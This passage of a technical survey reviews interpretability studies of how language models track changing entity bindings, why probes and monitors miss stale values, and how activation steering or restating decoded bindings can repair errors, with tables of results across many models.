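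Part of this effect comes from ambiguity, since a user who mentions an old preference again may be returning to it. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the repeated mention clearly describes the past, and changed only its position. Moving the mention closer to the question raised the rate at which Qwen returned the old value from 14.8 to 36.7 percent. GPT-4o never returned the old value with the mention in either position.

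### How a model applies a swap

To recognise a missed update in the activations, we need to know what a successful one looks like. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied short texts in which box R contains a rabbit, box S a sock and box T a toy. The contents of R and S are then swapped, and the model has to say what box R contains.

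The model could get the answer, "sock", in two obvious ways. It could rewrite its bindings as soon as it has processed the swap and then look up box R, which Oh and Demberg call a global state update. Or it could keep the original bindings and apply the swap only when a question names a box, which they call retrieval-conditioned rebinding.

In terms of binding IDs, boxes R, S and T start with the IDs 0, 1 and 2, and so do their contents. The second method needs only a rule that exchanges two IDs:

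ρ(0) = 1, ρ(1) = 0, ρ(2) = 2

When asked about box R, the model converts ID 0 into ID 1 and retrieves the sock, the object that has had ID 1 since the beginning.

Oh and Demberg tested four instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families. They first used causal mediation analysis, which patches activations one position and layer at a time to trace how information reaches the answer. Their paired texts differed only in the box in the question, the other box in the swap, or the object. Information about the object went directly from the word "sock" to the end of the question, in late layers. Information about the boxes went from the swap sentence through the question to the end.

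This suggests that rebinding happens at retrieval. If the model had rewritten its bindings after the swap, information about the sock should have passed through an updated representation of box R. In another test, patching at the full stop after the swap affected only the box named in the swap experiment's question, while patching at the colon before the answer had a stronger effect and worked for questions about all three boxes. So some information about the swap is available early, but the model seems to work out the new binding mainly when it answers.

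The next step was to find the attention heads responsible. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with the keys at earlier positions. The better a key matches, the more the head copies from that position. Oh and Demberg divide the update among five groups of heads.

1. Binding anchors write information about the swapped box and its binding into the residual stream.
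2. Swap position transmitters carry this information along the swap sentence.
3. Position updaters use it to attend to the box whose original binding now applies.
4. Dereferencers, at the end of the question, read the resulting address, which indicates where to find the object.
5. Answer retrievers attend to the object at that address and raise its logit.

To check whether these heads are sufficient, Oh and Demberg disabled all the others by replacing their outputs with averages. They repeated this with random sets of heads of the same size. The table gives the accuracy when the model chooses among the candidate objects.

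| Model | Heads kept | Full model | Selected heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Llama-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

In Gemma-9B, the final selection contained no binding anchors, perhaps because the information was already in the residual stream.

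The dereferencers seem to determine where the model attends. In Gemma-9B, copying their attention pattern from a text in which the answer came first raised the logit of "rabbit", the first object in the original text, by 6.79. When the source text differed only in its objects, copying the pattern raised the logit of the new object by only 0.26. In the Gemma models, the effects of changing the IDs in both the queries and the keys cancelled out, as they should if the heads match the IDs in the queries with those in the keys. In the Llama models, the effects did not cancel out, and most of the binding information was in the keys.

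Oh and Demberg also found the same flow of information with more boxes and an irrelevant second swap. But they identified the circuit in texts with a single swap, which most of the models solved almost perfectly. The circuit explains how an update succeeds, but we don't yet know which of its steps fails when a model misses an update.

The circuit may leave no complete updated record for a monitor to read after the swap. The activation at "sock" still carries its original ID, so a readout that pairs boxes and objects by their IDs would probably still put the sock in box S, even when the model is about to answer correctly.

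### Adding and removing objects

Other changes seem to work similarly. Tang and colleagues studied instructions that put a new object into a box. In CodeLlama-13B, partly different heads retrieve the new object and the original one, but both sets use the same residual-stream directions to pass on an object's position in the text. Both objects can therefore reach the last token as candidates. Keeping both is correct when the box now holds two objects, but when one object replaces another, the model also has to suppress the old one.

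Tang and colleagues found that when an object is removed, the model marks it with a tag that suppresses it whichever box the question is about. This would probably cause errors in a text where someone removes a jar from box 2 while another jar stays in box 5, because the tag could suppress both. A probe that detects the tag would correctly flag an update, but would not identify which box it applied to.

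### Long sequences of changes

A single swap needs little calculation. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained or fine-tuned models to predict the order of a few objects after long sequences of rearrangements. Many other tracking problems can be converted into this one.

The obvious method is to apply the rearrangements one at a time. If each layer applied one, eight rearrangements would need eight layers. Li and colleagues found no evidence of this. Their models instead learned to combine neighbouring rearrangements, which takes far fewer layers:

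a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃)

Here a₀ is the first rearrangement, a₁ the second, and so on. One layer computes the combined effect of each pair, and the next combines the pairs. After ℓ layers, the activation at a position represents the combined effect of the last 2^ℓ rearrangements, so eight rearrangements take three layers.

Some models first computed whether the number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used the same method to choose among the rest. The solution a model learned varied between training runs, and models that used this shortcut sometimes did worse on long sequences.

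The intermediate results describe rearrangements of the objects, not their current order. After two layers, the last position encodes the net effect of the last four rearrangements, such as "the first object moves to third place", but not yet which object is in third place after all eight. A probe for the current order would therefore fail at that layer, even though the model is computing the answer correctly.

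Models trained on ordinary text may not process updates one layer at a time. If CodeLlama-13B did, probes should find a box's earlier contents in earlier layers than its final contents. Tang and colleagues found instead that both became readable at about the same depth. They suggest that the model has little reason to work through the changes in order, because each instruction names the object it affects.

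Sometimes the current state is missing from the model's representations. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained small transformers on similar tasks. In one task, the 12 possible states fall into three classes of four. Late in the sequence, the model identified the class in 99.96 percent of cases but the exact state in only 24.98 percent, about the 25 percent expected from guessing within the class. Probes also identified the class but not the state within it. The model gave the four states in the class almost equal probabilities, so the entropy of its output would have revealed the uncertainty without a probe.

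### Readable values, unreadable status

Two studies tried to read the current value from ordinary models after it had changed. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli and colleagues found that probes identified the right task in many cases where the models answered wrongly. They also tried two harder versions of the test. In the overwritten version, a later instruction replaces an entity's task. In the scoped version, a task applies only inside a stated part of the text.

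In Pythia-1.4B, the probe found the right task in 63.9 percent of errors on the standard version, 30.7 percent on the overwritten version and 28.4 percent on the scoped one. Ravulapalli and colleagues describe the two lower figures as close to guessing among the tasks in the text, and report that differences in difficulty do not explain the drop. How close they are depends on the number of tasks, since guessing would be right 25 percent of the time with four tasks and 12.5 percent with eight.

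Stating in the prompt that the later instruction takes precedence did not improve the model's accuracy, which was 0.221 with the rule and 0.249 without it. The model's errors therefore probably don't come from misunderstanding this rule. These figures come from one fairly small model, so they don't show that larger models have the same problem.

In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) tested eight instruction-tuned models on MultiWOZ and SGD, two collections of dialogues in which users look for hotels, restaurants and other services. A user may ask for a hotel in one part of town and later change the area. The model then writes a database query. Dokme and Heck took readings at the last position before the query, where the model has to select what to include.

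Probes there were fairly accurate at identifying which kinds of information the user had specified, such as an area or a price range, but much less accurate at identifying the values. On 3,255 test cases, probes identified a value with 0.961 to 0.993 accuracy at the words where the user stated it, but with only 0.182 to 0.313 accuracy at the decision point three turns later.

Dokme and Heck took 304 cases in which a user changed a value and trained probes to choose between the old value and the new one, so chance accuracy was 0.5. Probes read the old value where it was mentioned with an accuracy of 0.868 to 0.898, and the new value where it was mentioned with an accuracy of 0.885 to 0.941. At the decision point, they identified which value now applied with an accuracy of 0.477 to 0.576. On pairs of constructed dialogues that differed only in a final cue, their accuracy was 0.510 to 0.591.

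The high accuracy at the mentions is unsurprising because later tokens can't change earlier activations. For the same reason, a monitor that collects values from their mentions will find both the old value and the new one, and these readings won't show which is current.

The models often did better than the probes. Dokme and Heck counted a constructed pair as correct only if the model chose the right value in both dialogues, so random guessing would score 0.25. Qwen-7B scored 0.027, so it almost never changed its choice correctly with the cue. Llama-70B scored 0.721. When the probe was wrong, Mistral-24B and the two models with about 70 billion parameters still chose correctly 76 to 82 percent of the time.

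### Old mentions still affect the answer

An old value that remains readable might be harmless if the model no longer used it. Dokme and Heck tested whether the model still used the old value by blocking its attention to the words that contained it. They used 214 pairs of dialogues in which the same value was current in one dialogue and out of date in the other. They measured how much blocking attention to those words reduced the model's preference for that value over the new one.

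Hiding the mention lowered the value's relative log-probability by 14.66 on average when the value was current and by 6.31 when it was out of date. The models therefore distinguish current values from out-of-date ones, even though the probes could not detect the difference. But an out-of-date value still has considerable influence.

Just after an update, all eight models depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, four models depended more on the old mention, and the other four showed no detectable difference.

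Old mentions also cause some real errors. Dokme and Heck took queries that a model had answered with an out-of-date value and repeated them with the old mention hidden. This corrected 17 of 28 errors (61 percent) in Qwen-7B and 47 of 121 (39 percent) in Llama-8B. Hiding random or unrelated words corrected only 7 to 11 percent. The method isn't a practical repair, because the experimenters had to know which value was out of date.

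They also built a controller in which a probe determines which kinds of information belong in the query, and fixed rules take the latest value from the user's own words rather than from the activations. Across five models, it raised the share of exactly correct queries from 31.8 to 62.1 percent. Of the entries the model had left out, the controller restored 83.3 percent when the model favoured the right value, but only 13.1 percent when the model favoured the wrong one.

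### An AUROC below one half

In these dialogues, the new value appears in the text. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) designed a harder case in *Computation, Not Memory*, where the model has to work out the new value. An agent manages three log files and a report, each either locked or unlocked. It has to archive the unlocked log files without touching any locked file, using one command per turn for up to eight turns.

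The first message gives the lock state of each file. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job switches the lock of a random file and reports the file's name but not its new state. To know whether a file is locked, the agent has to start from its last stated value and count the switches since then. If beta.log was unlocked and its lock has switched once, it is now locked, although this appears nowhere in the text.

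Mouseli and Moayedi measured what the model would say about a file f by asking whether it is currently locked and comparing the probabilities of the two possible answers:

s_f = log p(locked) − log p(unlocked)

They calculated the AUROC of this score against the true state, first with reasoning switched off and then after the model had written its own reasoning. The AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen locked file scores higher than a randomly chosen unlocked one.

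| Model | Last stated value | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Still current | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-8B | Out of date | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Still current | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Out of date | 0.56 | 0.56 |

An AUROC well below 0.5 means the score ranks files in the wrong order more often than not. Suppose two locked files have scores of −2 and 1, and two unlocked files have scores of 0 and 3. The locked file scores higher in only one of the four locked-unlocked pairs, so the AUROC is 0.25. Reversing the sign of every score would raise it to 0.75.

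Qwen3-8B's AUROC of 0.28 therefore means that its answers tend to follow the old value. Reversing those answers would raise the AUROC to 0.72, but only for files whose stated value is out of date. A monitor that can identify those files has already counted the switches, so it could work out the lock directly. Qwen3.5-9B's AUROC of 0.56 is close to chance, so its answers do not clearly favour either value.

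Averaging over all files hides the problem. The overall AUROC for Qwen3-8B without reasoning was 0.866 because most of the stated values were still current. A developer who saw only this figure might trust the readout in the cases where it is usually wrong.

Linear probes on Qwen3-8B's activations also got worse after a switch. They scored 0.83 to 0.97 on current values, depending on the file and layer, and 0.47 to 0.69 on outdated ones. Unlike the model's answers, the probes' predictions did not consistently favour the old value.

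Even the probes' success on current values may owe little to the model. Mouseli and Moayedi compared the probes with a TF-IDF classifier, which uses only word frequencies and gives more weight to rarer words. Across all cases, the probes had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on locked and unlocked files) of 0.79, and the text classifier had 0.77. On pairs of histories with a switched lock, the text classifier never separated the files in the direction of the current state. This comparison is a useful check because activations add little to a monitor if word counts do almost as well.

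### A case where the new value is readable

Guo and colleagues trained linear probes on the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, at the position where the answer begins, to choose among 21 possible values. When the models returned an old value, the probes still gave the current value an average probability of 84.8 percent in Qwen and 82.2 percent in Llama, compared with 3.2 to 6.4 percent with randomly reassigned labels. After adjusting for length, the probes' scores were only about 7 percent lower on these errors than on correct answers.

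By this measure, many stale bindings are legible failures, and comparing the probe's output with the model's answer should detect them. But random labels are a lenient control, because they would not reveal whether the probe had learned a regularity in the dialogues, such as that a value repeated just before the question is usually out of date. A stricter test would keep all the statements and change only which one is the latest.

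Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. In Guo and colleagues' dialogues, the new value appears in the text and the question names the variable, so the model has had a chance to retrieve the value by the last position. Dokme and Heck took their readings before the model had started its query. When they supplied the name of the missing entry, such as the hotel's area, probes at that position identified its value with an accuracy of 0.618 to 0.942, far higher than one step earlier. In the file task, the model has to calculate the new value rather than retrieve it from the text.

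This does not explain the result for overwritten tasks in Pythia-1.4B, where the new task appears in the text and the question names the entity. The model may be too weak to track the replacement, or the probes may differ in what they detect. Running both probes on the same texts and models would help distinguish these explanations.

### Why attention favours old values

If the current value is available, something must prevent the model from choosing it. Guo and colleagues measured how much attention goes to the old values at the position where the answer begins:

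ρ_old = A_old / (A_old + A_current)

A_old is the total attention to the old values, and A_current is the attention to the current value. In Qwen, ρ_old was 19.4 percentage points higher on failures than on correct answers, after adjusting for length.

They explain this with a simplified one-layer transformer that copies each value with a probability equal to its share of attention. If the current value has the attention score s_c and the k old ones have scores s_1 to s_k, then

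P(current) / P(any old value) = e^(s_c/T) / Σ_j e^(s_j/T)

where T sets how strongly attention favours high scores. Suppose T is 1 and the current value's score is higher than each old value's by 1. With one old value, the model copies the current value 73 percent of the time. With eight, it does so only 25 percent of the time, although the current value's score hasn't changed.

Each of the eight old values would still have a probability of only 9 percent, so a model that always chose the most likely value would answer correctly. It would fail only if an old value scored higher than the current one or occurred several times. Guo and colleagues show that an old value can score higher because, in the position encoding that many models use, a more recent position does not always produce a higher score.

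They also tested the explanation by patching. In 120 texts that Qwen had answered wrongly, they renamed the variable in the earlier statements so that the old values no longer competed, and Qwen then answered correctly. They copied activations from these correct runs into the failed ones. Copying late layers restored 78.1 percent of the difference between the scores of the current and old values, while copying early and middle layers restored none of it. Copying only the keys at the old values restored 49.2 percent, but copying the keys at the current value made the error worse.

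Attention might therefore provide a warning even when a probe does not. But calculating ρ_old requires knowing which words contain the current value and which contain old ones, and software with this information could check the answer directly.

### When the detector stays silent

If the probe reads the same old value that the model gives, the signed disagreement score rates the stale answer as safe, and the detector gives no warning.

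If a probe chooses between the old and new values at random, its choice differs from half of the wrong answers and half of the right ones. The detector's alarms therefore give no information about which answers are wrong.

The same monitor can have both problems, and its average performance may not show either. Developers would have to test it separately on values that have changed and check whether its errors tend toward the old value or are evenly spread. If they tend toward the old value, the monitor would do worse by counting the probe's agreement as evidence of correctness than by ignoring it.

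A warning at the moment of the update would not be enough either. In Pythia-160M, Guo and colleagues replaced the attention key at the update with one from a successful run. This corrected 92.8 percent of errors when the question came immediately afterwards, but only 8.7 percent of the same errors when the rest of the dialogue, including another mention of the old value, came first. Even if a monitor finds that an update is well encoded, the model may not use it later.

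### What a probe at chance leaves open

When a probe can't read the new value, the model may still have the information it needs but not have combined it yet. In Oh and Demberg's circuit, information about the swap stays separate from the original bindings until the question arrives, so a probe for the contents of box R could fail after the swap even though the model has both.

The information may also be in a form that the probe was not trained to recognise, such as the net effect of several changes or the address of an object. More flexible probes don't necessarily help. Dokme and Heck tried nonlinear probes on four models and got accuracies of 0.494 to 0.559, about the same as with linear probes.

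To interpret a failed probe, one can test it on questions that the model answers correctly. If it is at chance there too, it is missing something that the model uses, and its failure on wrong answers is little evidence of what caused them. This happened with some of Dokme and Heck's larger models, which often chose the current value when the probe did not. If the probe works on correct answers and fails only on wrong ones, it is more likely that the model missed the update, although it could still encode the new value differently in those cases.

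## Can editing the activations correct a wrong binding?

If a probe reads "ring" from the activations but the model is about to answer "coin", one could try editing the activations towards "ring". Many experiments have shown that edits can change a binding, but in most of them the model was already right and the experimenter chose the new answer. These experiments show that the edited activations control the answer. Correcting a mistake is harder because the right answer isn't known in advance, so the edit needs a target from another source, such as a probe. On one synthetic task, editing towards the probe's reading raised the accuracy of all eight models tested, by 0.7 to 43 percentage points. The gains were smallest in the two most accurate models, where such an edit can easily introduce more errors than it corrects.

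### Changing a correct answer to a chosen one

Feng and Steinhardt changed models' answers by swapping the binding vectors of entities in the text. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* instead describes an edit to the question. The models read two entity-attribute pairs followed by one of the entities, and have to output that entity's attribute. For example, the correct output after "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" is "tall". If the models use binding IDs, the activation at the last "Bob" should contain the ID of the second pair.

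To change the answer to "friendly", the experimenters replaced this ID:

h′ = h − m₁ + m₀

Here h is the activation at the last word, m₀ is its average over many texts that ask about the first entity, and m₁ is its average over texts that ask about the second. As in Feng and Steinhardt's exchange, the particular names cancel out in the averages. A trial counts as a flip if the model then outputs the other entity's attribute.

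The flip rate was 100 percent in both a 12-layer transformer and a network with no attention. But the rate depended heavily on the training data. It was 23 percent after training on a vocabulary of five words, and 44 percent when each word had appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute. According to the paper, varied data forces a network to learn abstract tags, while restricted data lets it rely on particular words. These networks were all small and trained from scratch on this one task, so the perfect flip rates are weak evidence of how reliably the edit would work in an ordinary language model.

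Results vary more in pretrained models. Oh and Demberg shifted the binding ID in the queries of the attention heads that find the answer's address. This changed which binding received the most attention in 47 percent of cases in Gemma-9B, but in only 1 to 6 percent in the other three models, where a random shift of the same size changed it more often. The edit affected only one group of heads, so it is a narrower test than changing the whole residual stream. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* reports that larger edits along the directions of its entity-relation grid worked in both Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Steering either the entity in the question or the last token lowered the logit of the original answer and raised that of the chosen one.

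An edit also has to be made in the right place. *Slot Machines* (2026) studied texts that describe several characters in turn, such as Alice, Bob, Chuck and Dani. The activations at Bob's description also contain a copy of the information about Alice, and those at Dani's contain a copy of the information about Chuck. The experimenters wrote a second text with Alice's and Chuck's names swapped, then asked the model which character had a certain trait. Copying the activations at Alice's and Chuck's own descriptions from the second text changed the answer. Copying those at Bob's and Dani's descriptions had no effect, so editing the copies there would not correct a wrong binding, even if a probe could read them accurately.

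### Restoring a blurred tag

An experiment on images comes closer to repair because it corrected mistakes that the model made on its own. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) studied Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that processes both images and text. The model was given a picture of several coloured shapes and a caption that described all but one of them, and it had to describe the one left out. It first locates that object, then uses the position as a tag to retrieve its colour and shape.

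In a simpler task with four objects, Assouel and colleagues swapped the position tags of two objects by adding and subtracting an average difference, much as Feng and Steinhardt had done with text. When they edited the layers that retrieve the features, the model named the other object's colour 93 to 99 percent of the time.

When objects share colours and shapes, the model makes more mistakes and its position tags are weaker. Assouel and colleagues tested whether the weaker tags cause the mistakes. At layer 18, they replaced the activation at the last token with an average from pictures of clearly different objects, in which the missing object was in the same place. Accuracy rose from 0.89 to 0.94 with nine objects and from 0.59 to 0.70 with sixteen. On pictures of clearly different objects, accuracy was 0.99 with nine objects and 0.79 with sixteen, so the cleaner tag recovered about half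 of the lost accuracy.

This is good evidence that weak tags cause some binding errors. It is limited as a repair method, though, because the experimenters had to know where the missing object was to choose the right average.

### Steering towards the probe's reading

Ravulapalli and colleagues tested a repair that can be applied without knowing the right answer. They used the same kind of list as in their detection experiment, but with six pairs and 256 tokens of code-like filler. For each model, they ran 1,200 trials and set aside 400 for the final test.

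They used the other trials to train the probe and to choose the layer where it was most accurate on the model's errors. At that layer, they also calculated a class mean μ_c for each task c by averaging the activations at the last token of the question over the training trials where c was the right answer. Repairing a new answer then takes five steps.

1. Run the model and note the task e that it would output.
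2. Use the probe to decode a task ĉ from the activation h at the last token of the question, choosing among the six tasks in the list.
3. If ĉ and e are the same, leave the activation alone.
4. Otherwise, subtract the class mean of e from that of ĉ, and scale the difference to length 1.
5. Multiply the result by a fraction α of the length of h, add it to h, and run the remaining layers again.

When the probe and the output disagree, the edited activation is

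h′ = h + α‖h‖ · (μ_ĉ − μ_e) / ‖μ_ĉ − μ_e‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. In the main results, α is 0.5. The method still needs labelled examples to train the probe and calculate the class means, but not the right answer to the question at hand.

In the box example, suppose that activations have only two coordinates, h is (6, 8), and the class means are (4, 1) for "ring" and (1, 5) for "coin". Suppose the later layers score each word by the dot product of h and its class mean. "Coin" scores 6 × 1 + 8 × 5 = 46 and "ring" scores 6 × 4 + 8 × 1 = 32, so the model would answer "coin". A separately trained probe predicts "ring". The "ring" mean minus the "coin" mean is (3, −4), which has length 5. Since h has length 10 and α is 0.5, the edit also has length 5, so it adds (3, −4) to h and produces (9, 4). Now "ring" scores 40 and "coin" scores 29, so the model answers "ring".

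The edit changes the value the model retrieved for one question. It doesn't change the activations at box A or the ring, so if the model tends to confuse the two boxes, the next question about box A may need another edit.

### Results on eight models

The repair raised accuracy in all eight models, by 0.168 on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.066 to 0.280). The last three columns of the table show the share of errors corrected by an edit towards the probe's reading, towards the true answer, and in a random direction.

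| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correct answers kept | Repaired, probe's reading | Repaired, true answer | Repaired, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.323 | 0.752 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.323 | 0.693 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.487 | 0.760 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.472 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
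| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.320 | 0.415 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.247 | 0.287 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 0.887 | 0.907 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.890 | 0.897 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

The gains ranged from 0.430 in Pythia-1.4B to 0.007 in Qwen2.5-14B. On 400 test trials, a gain of 0.007 is a net improvement of three answers, which could easily be chance. The larger gains are more reliable, because Ravulapalli and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random seeds on four of the weaker models and accuracy rose in all 12 runs. The average gain was 0.421 in Pythia-1.4B, 0.358 in Pythia-6.9B and 0.258 in OLMo-2-7B. The gains in Qwen2.5-7B varied more, from 0.033 to 0.132.

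Random edits of the same length at the same layer repaired only 2 to 18 percent of errors, so the improvement doesn't come from disturbing the activations. But this control is fairly easy to beat, because a random direction rarely points towards any of the tasks in the list. Another control would be to steer towards one of the five other tasks, chosen at random. When the model is wrong, this would hit the right task one time in five, so it should repair about a fifth of the errors that an edit towards the true answer repairs. That is 0.94 / 5, or about 19 percent, for Pythia-1.4B and about 4 percent for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. The repair did better than this estimate in all eight models, so the probe's readings add information.

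Steering towards the true answer shows how much the edit could achieve with a perfect probe. In six of the models it repaired at least 88 percent of errors, so the probe was the main limit in those models. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B it repaired only 18 percent, so even a perfect probe would have helped little at that layer. Ravulapalli and colleagues also tested an edit at the very end of the network, which raises the logit of the true answer almost directly. It repaired 99 to 100 percent of errors in every model. Forcing a known answer is easy at that point, so the difficulty is in identifying which answer to steer towards.

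On a task with one-word answers, a developer could skip the edit and output the probe's choice. In a separate set of trials on Pythia-1.4B, the probe was right on 83 percent of the model's errors, whereas steering repaired 67 percent in the main experiment. Although the trials differ, this suggests that outputting the probe's choice would be more effective than steering here. Steering is more interesting as evidence that the model's later layers respond to the decoded binding. It might be more useful when a binding affects a longer answer, because the model would write the rest itself, but this experiment did not test that.

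### When a repair lowers accuracy

The repair can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one if the probe misreads the binding. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, lost 36 percent of its correct answers.

Let a be the model's accuracy before the repair, k the share of correct answers that it keeps, and r the share of errors that the repair corrects. Out of all answers, a fraction a was correct, and a·k of them stay correct. A fraction 1 − a was wrong, and (1 − a)·r of them become correct. The accuracy after the repair is therefore

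a·k + (1 − a)·r

For Pythia-1.4B, this gives 0.323 × 0.93 + 0.677 × 0.67 = 0.754. The measured accuracy was 0.752, and the difference comes from rounding.

A repair raises accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it breaks, so (1 − a)·r must be larger than a·(1 − k). Solving for a gives

a < r / (r + 1 − k)

For Qwen2.5-14B, with r = 0.52 and k = 0.94, the limit is about 0.90. The model's accuracy was 0.89, just below the limit, which explains why it gained almost nothing. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the limit is only 0.42.

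If a model with an accuracy of 0.99 had the same k and r as Qwen2.5-14B, its accuracy after the repair would be 0.99 × 0.94 + 0.01 × 0.52, or about 0.94. Out of 1,000 answers, the repair would correct about 5 and break about 59. This is only a calculation, and k would probably be higher in practice because a task that is easy for the model is often easy for the probe as well. Even so, with r = 0.52, the repair could break at most about one correct answer in 190 without lowering the model's accuracy.

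A developer could raise k by making the edit only when the probe is very confident, but this would correct fewer errors. Making the edit stronger doesn't solve the problem. When Ravulapalli and colleagues raised α from 0.5 to 2, the gain grew slightly in Pythia-1.4B, from 0.430 to 0.453, but fell in Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.112 to 0.050. The share of correct answers that DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B kept fell from 86 to 46 percent.

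### A wrong target or the wrong place

A repair can fail because the probe supplies the wrong target or because an edit at the chosen place has little influence on the answer. Steering towards the true answer helps tell these problems apart.

In a separate experiment, Ravulapalli and colleagues edited eight models at a fixed place instead of choosing the layer for each one. In four Pythia models, the edit corrected 24.5 to 59.3 percent of errors, compared with 7.3 to 13.6 percent for edits in random directions. In four other models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, it corrected at most 18.9 percent. Even edits that used the true answer corrected only 13.0 to 37.8 percent of the errors in those four models. The probes had read the right task in at least 47 percent of each model's errors, so they did not cause the low correction rates. The edit was probably at a place that had little influence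 on these models' answers, so a developer would have to find a suitable layer for each new model.

Ravulapalli and Chadha tested the same kind of repair on public checkpoints from different steps in the training of two Pythia models. The table shows how many errors each edit corrected.

| Model | Training step | Errors | Towards the true answer | Towards the probe's reading | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
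| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 221 | 29 | 18 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8,000 | 214 | 98 | 35 | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 143,000 | 182 | 159 | 100 | 15 |

At step 1,000, even editing Pythia-1.4B's activations toward the true answer had almost no effect. By step 8,000, this edit corrected 239 of the 298 errors (80 percent), while editing toward the probe's reading corrected only 56 (19 percent). The two edits are identical whenever the probe is right, so the probe was wrong on at least 239 − 56 = 183 of the errors. At this stage, then, the model already responded to the edit, but the probe's reading was usually the wrong target. In Pythia-6.9B, the effects of both edits grew throughout training, so the cause of the improvement is less clear.

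When Ravulapalli and Chadha applied the repair to all trials at step 8,000, it lowered accuracy from 0.255 to 0.238 for Pythia-1.4B and from 0.201 to 0.190 for Pythia-6.9B. At the end of training, the same procedure raised accuracy from 0.323 to 0.753 for Pythia-1.4B and from 0.321 to 0.597 for Pythia-6.9B.

Why the edit works is only partly understood. Ravulapalli and colleagues measured how strongly the output responds to small changes along the binding direction and found that the response was no weaker on trials the model gets wrong. This suggests that the later layers do not ignore the direction on those trials. The researchers have not identified what the later layers do with the edited activation.

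### Putting the decoded binding back into the text

Instead of editing activations, a monitor can write the binding decoded by the probe into the text just before the question, for example "engine: repair", and let the model answer again. Ravulapalli and colleagues call this re-presenting the binding. They tested it on six models, each with three random seeds, using eight pairs and 64 tokens of filler. As a control, they added a wrong binding in the same format.

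| Model | No change | Decoded binding, every question | Decoded binding, flagged questions only | Wrong binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.228 | 0.477 | 0.438 | 0.119 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.215 | 0.617 | 0.566 | 0.153 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.279 | 0.687 | 0.698 | 0.249 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.699 | 0.820 | 0.859 | 0.567 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.761 | 0.867 | 0.893 | 0.624 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 0.941 | 0.888 | 0.914 | 0.837 |

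Adding a line with the decoded binding to every question raised accuracy by 0.205 on average (confidence interval 0.076 to 0.330). Adding a wrong binding lowered accuracy in all 18 runs, by 0.096 on average, so the line's content matters, not just its format. Adding the line only when the probe and the output disagreed gave about the same average gain. This selective method worked better than adding the line every time in the three most accurate models, worse in the two Pythia models, and about the same in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Both methods lowered accuracy in the most accurate model, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, as expected from the accuracy formula.

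The gain of 0.205 is larger than the 0.168 from steering, but the two experiments used different lists, filler and sets of models. The gain for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B is hard to explain. Re-presenting the probe's readings raised the model's accuracy from 0.279 to 0.687, yet the probe was right on only 13.8 percent of the model's errors in the detection experiment, which also used eight pairs and 64 tokens of filler. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy without repair also differs between these two experiments, at 0.571 in one and 0.761 in the other, so the conditions were probably not the same. The records of individual trials in the re-presentation experiment no longer exist, which makes the difference hard to trace. Ravulapalli and colleagues rest their causal claim on the steering experiment.

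Ravulapalli and Chadha repeated the wrong-binding control on real Python programs, asking for a variable's final value, and got a different result from the one on synthetic lists. Restating a wrong value also repaired errors in every model they tested. In their clearest case, a DeepSeek model, restating the decoded value scored 0.49 and restating a wrong one scored 0.33. Some of the benefit on real code therefore does not depend on what the probe decodes.

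### Restating a binding that is already known

Much larger gains are possible when the correct binding is available. Karim and colleagues restated the correct binding every 128 tokens in the filler before the question. On their task with two variables and 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. When one key received three values in turn and the question asked for the first, the model's accuracy rose from 0 to 76.3 percent.

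These figures show what a perfect source of bindings could achieve, not what a probe could, because the method needs the right answer. A model could also do well simply by repeating the value it has just seen several times. Restating a wrong value, or inserting an irrelevant line in the same format, could check for this. Karim and colleagues describe both controls but report results only for the true binding.

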